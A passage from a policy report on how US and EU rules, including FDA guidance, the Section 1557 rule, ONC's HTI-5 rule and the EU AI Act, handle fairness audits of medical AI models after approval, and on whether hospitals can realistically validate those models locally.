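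The FDA's most relevant guidance is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes 67 pages of recommendations covering a product from design to use. According to *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA wants developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor for drift after sale. The FDA had earlier put the guidance on its B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The final version would still be only a recommendation, but developers who ignore FDA recommendations risk a slower review.

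Little public evidence exists on how cleared devices perform. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous cohorts and limited subgroup analyses. The other devices may have been tested, since developers also submit results to the FDA that never appear in a registry or journal, but a hospital often can't look up how a cleared model performs in each group of patients.

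### Pre-agreed changes to a model

A developer who retrains a cleared model may need new permission to sell it. The developer can make changes without a new application if they are covered by a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan describes future changes, sets out how to test each one, and assesses the risks. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and reissued it in August 2025.

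Whether such a plan protects fairness depends on its acceptance criteria. The debiased model from the start of this report found 272 of 320 sick patients in group A and 84 of 100 in group B. Suppose an updated version finds 282 in group A and 78 in group B. Overall sensitivity rises from 84.8% to 85.7%, so the update meets a criterion that overall sensitivity must not fall. But the gap between the groups grows from 1 percentage point to 10. To stop this update, the plan would need a separate limit for each group and a test set large enough to enforce those limits.

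### Monitoring by the government

Yesil (2026) reports in a company blog post, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, that regulators have lacked a central way to track more than 1,600 authorised AI devices after deployment, and that the FDA has now contracted with ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to provide one. A surveillance system could detect fairness drift only if hospitals supplied each patient's group and a later diagnosis along with the model's output. Incident reports alone would have the weakness described above, however many hospitals submitted them.

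The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI. In August 2026 it requested comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, in a discussion paper that imposes no requirements (FDA, 2026).

### The non-discrimination rule for hospitals

Device law applies mainly to manufacturers, but Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals. It prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation under Section 1557 in 2024, and § 92.210 of it covers "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models as well as simpler aids such as flowcharts and scoring formulas. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises the duty as taking steps to identify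 and mitigate discrimination when using these tools.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated provisions of the 2024 regulation that had expanded the definition of sex discrimination (LeadingAge, *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*). HHS (2026) confirmed in a June notice that the other provisions remain in force. These include the section on decision tools, and hospitals have had to comply with its specific duties since May 2025.

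Those duties require a hospital to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to find tools that use input variables measuring race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and then reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. They suit a kidney formula with a term for race much better than an X-ray model. The X-ray model's only input is an image, which reveals race, sex and age even though nobody enters them as variables. A hospital could therefore argue that the duty to search doesn't cover the model. The general ban on discriminating through such tools would still apply, but it doesn't require the hospital to measure anything.

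What counts as "reasonable" also varies by hospital. When the department issued the rule, it said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. An academic centre that never checked its models would be in a weaker position than a rural hospital that relied on the vendor's documents. One test before purchase is not a complete defence for either, because the duty is ongoing. But the rule does not specify an audit of error rates, let alone an annual one.

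### The end of model cards in health records

The information hospitals get from developers is about to become less predictable. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who paid for the tool, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. The attributes also include the tool's fairness on test data, its fairness on local data, and how often the developer checks fairness over time. Developers can mark some entries as unavailable, including fairness on local data. The rule therefore lets users see whether anyone has repeated the audit, but it doesn't require anyone to do so.

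A new rule, HTI-5, removes this requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives its effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirement remains in force for about three more weeks. The original proposal would have dropped 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final version drops 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still abolishes the model cards. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, this includes ending federal certification audits of how developers monitor drift.

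The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) presents its rule in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) as reducing burdens and promoting innovation. Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for dropping the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show how much the model cards alone cost.

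A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some objected that the cards were mainly for the staff who buy, approve and oversee a hospital's software, not for clinicians at the bedside. This seems right for fairness in particular, since a gap between groups matters to a committee choosing a model but is of little use to a doctor with one patient. ONC's third reason is also weaker than it looks, because many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the non-discrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left, and what counts as a reasonable effort under that rule depends partly on what the developer has disclosed.

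Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital buying a standard product has less bargaining power.

### What EU law will require from 2028

The EU's AI Act contains more specific duties on bias than any of the US rules, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's summary, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety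 law. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* lists medical devices among these products. Diagnostic software counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it would for the X-ray model.

Four articles of the Act bear on a fairness audit:

- Article 10 covers data. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must suit the people and the geographical setting for which the system is intended. Providers must examine them for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them.
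- Article 13 covers instructions. Where appropriate, these must state how the system performs for specific groups.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, maintained throughout the system's life.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to evaluate whether it continues to comply.

A random split of one hospital's archive would be a doubtful basis for compliance with Article 10 if the developer sold the model across Europe. The Act also requires more than an audit of the finished model, because developers must look for bias in the data, where the missing patients and wrong diagnoses described earlier originate. But it doesn't specify which fairness measure to use or how large a disparity is acceptable.

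Article 72 comes closest, in either jurisdiction, to requiring providers to repeat the audit. Providers must evaluate whether their systems still meet requirements that include those on data and accuracy, and it is hard to see how they could show that a model still works for the intended groups without separating its results by group. A provider could argue that the article mentions neither subgroups nor intervals, and that overall performance data are enough. Nobody can settle this from practice yet, because Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that put medical devices in that category have been postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include those rules but not Article 72 itself.

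Two other provisions could narrow these duties. The Act exempts systems already on sale when the obligations begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a model sold in 2027 and left unchanged might never have to comply. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already contains similar ones for AI. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* mentions medical devices as one such area.

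Until then, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies. Manufacturers must run post-market surveillance and, for most diagnostic software, update a safety report every year or every two years, so a test before sale is not enough in the EU even now. However, the regulation concerns a device's overall safety and performance and doesn't require manufacturers to report error rates by ethnic group or sex.

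European hospitals often hold no data on ethnicity, which privacy law treats as especially sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This amendment removes one obstacle for hospitals that want to compare groups, but those without ethnicity data would still need to obtain it.

### How many hospitals check their models

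Because so little is required, checks after approval depend largely on the hospital. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey answered by 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% (about 40% of all hospitals) had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% (about 29% of all hospitals) had evaluated them for bias.

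These figures may overstate the number of proper fairness audits, because hospitals reported on themselves and "evaluated for bias" could mean anything from a single comparison of average scores to a regular audit with confirmed diagnoses. The survey is also three years old and predates the compliance date of the non-discrimination rule, so more hospitals may check now. Probably the most useful finding for policy is that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Yet 79% of the hospitals with models had some from their health-record software supplier, and these are the products that HTI-5 affects.

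Accreditation requirements could raise these numbers, since hospitals depend on accreditation for much of their income. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits thousands of US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends that hospitals assess tools for risk and bias and keep monitoring their quality after deployment. The guidance is voluntary, and accreditation did not depend on it at publication.

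### Central approval or local validation

Those who favour a single central approval can point to the sample sizes. In the earlier example, certifying a tolerance of 5 points took 776 sick patients from the smaller group, and a developer who draws on many hospitals can find that many far more easily than one hospital can. A central reviewer can also demand the training data and the model's raw scores, and require the developer to fix faults. A hospital usually can't do any of this with a product it has bought. Patients would also pay for the same test 2,000 times if 2,000 hospitals each repeated it.

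External validation means testing a model at a hospital other than the one where developers built it. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that success at one outside hospital doesn't establish that the model will work at the next, because patients, equipment and practice differ, and that even a good local result becomes outdated as these change. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards, much as software companies keep testing programs in operation.

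The evidence on transfer supports their criticism of one-off approval. Fairness often failed to carry over to another hospital, or even to another ward, and a larger sample at the approval stage would not have revealed this. Lunde adds that other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so a model can reach patients in poorer countries without any test on people like them.

It is less clear that local validation can take over the job. If the law required annual subgroup audits, a hospital with 25 confirmed cases a year in the smaller group would nearly always get an inconclusive result. A small local test is still well worth running to catch gross failures, such as a model that can't read images from the hospital's scanner. But "Replaced" in the paper's title goes too far for fairness, because detecting small gaps requires large samples.

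The other objection is cost, which the survey results suggest is a serious problem. In the earlier example, reviewing a tenth of one group's unflagged X-rays took 28 hours. The same review for two groups and ten models would take about 560 hours a year, nearly a third of a full-time doctor's working time, not counting the time needed to collect follow-up diagnoses and analyse the results. A rich hospital can absorb this, but a poor one may have to choose between using models unchecked and not using them. Either choice could widen the differences in care that the audit is supposed to prevent. Exempting small hospitals would spare them the expense but leave their patients with the least protection.

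Shared testing is the usual answer. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposes common facilities where developers and hospitals could have models evaluated. Pencina and Shah, who also called for local validation, helped to write it. A laboratory could provide the experts and the large samples. But unless it used data from the hospital in question, its evaluation would be another external validation, with the weakness that Youssef and colleagues describe.

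A registry comes closer to combining the two, because its data come from the hospitals that use the model. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares imaging models' outputs with radiologists' reports at participating sites. If such a registry recorded each patient's group, small hospitals could pool their few cases. But it would inherit the reports' errors, so someone would still have to re-examine patients whom nobody flagged.

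Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, provides a small example of what such re-examination can find. It has been testing AI that decides whether to approve treatments in advance, and Nonalgorithmic describes records from the pilot that a lawsuit made public. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the approval rate to 84%, reversing more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The published rates don't measure fairness because they aren't broken down by patient group, but the government has them because it required human review and kept the results. No comparable requirement exists for patients whom a diagnostic model doesn't flag.
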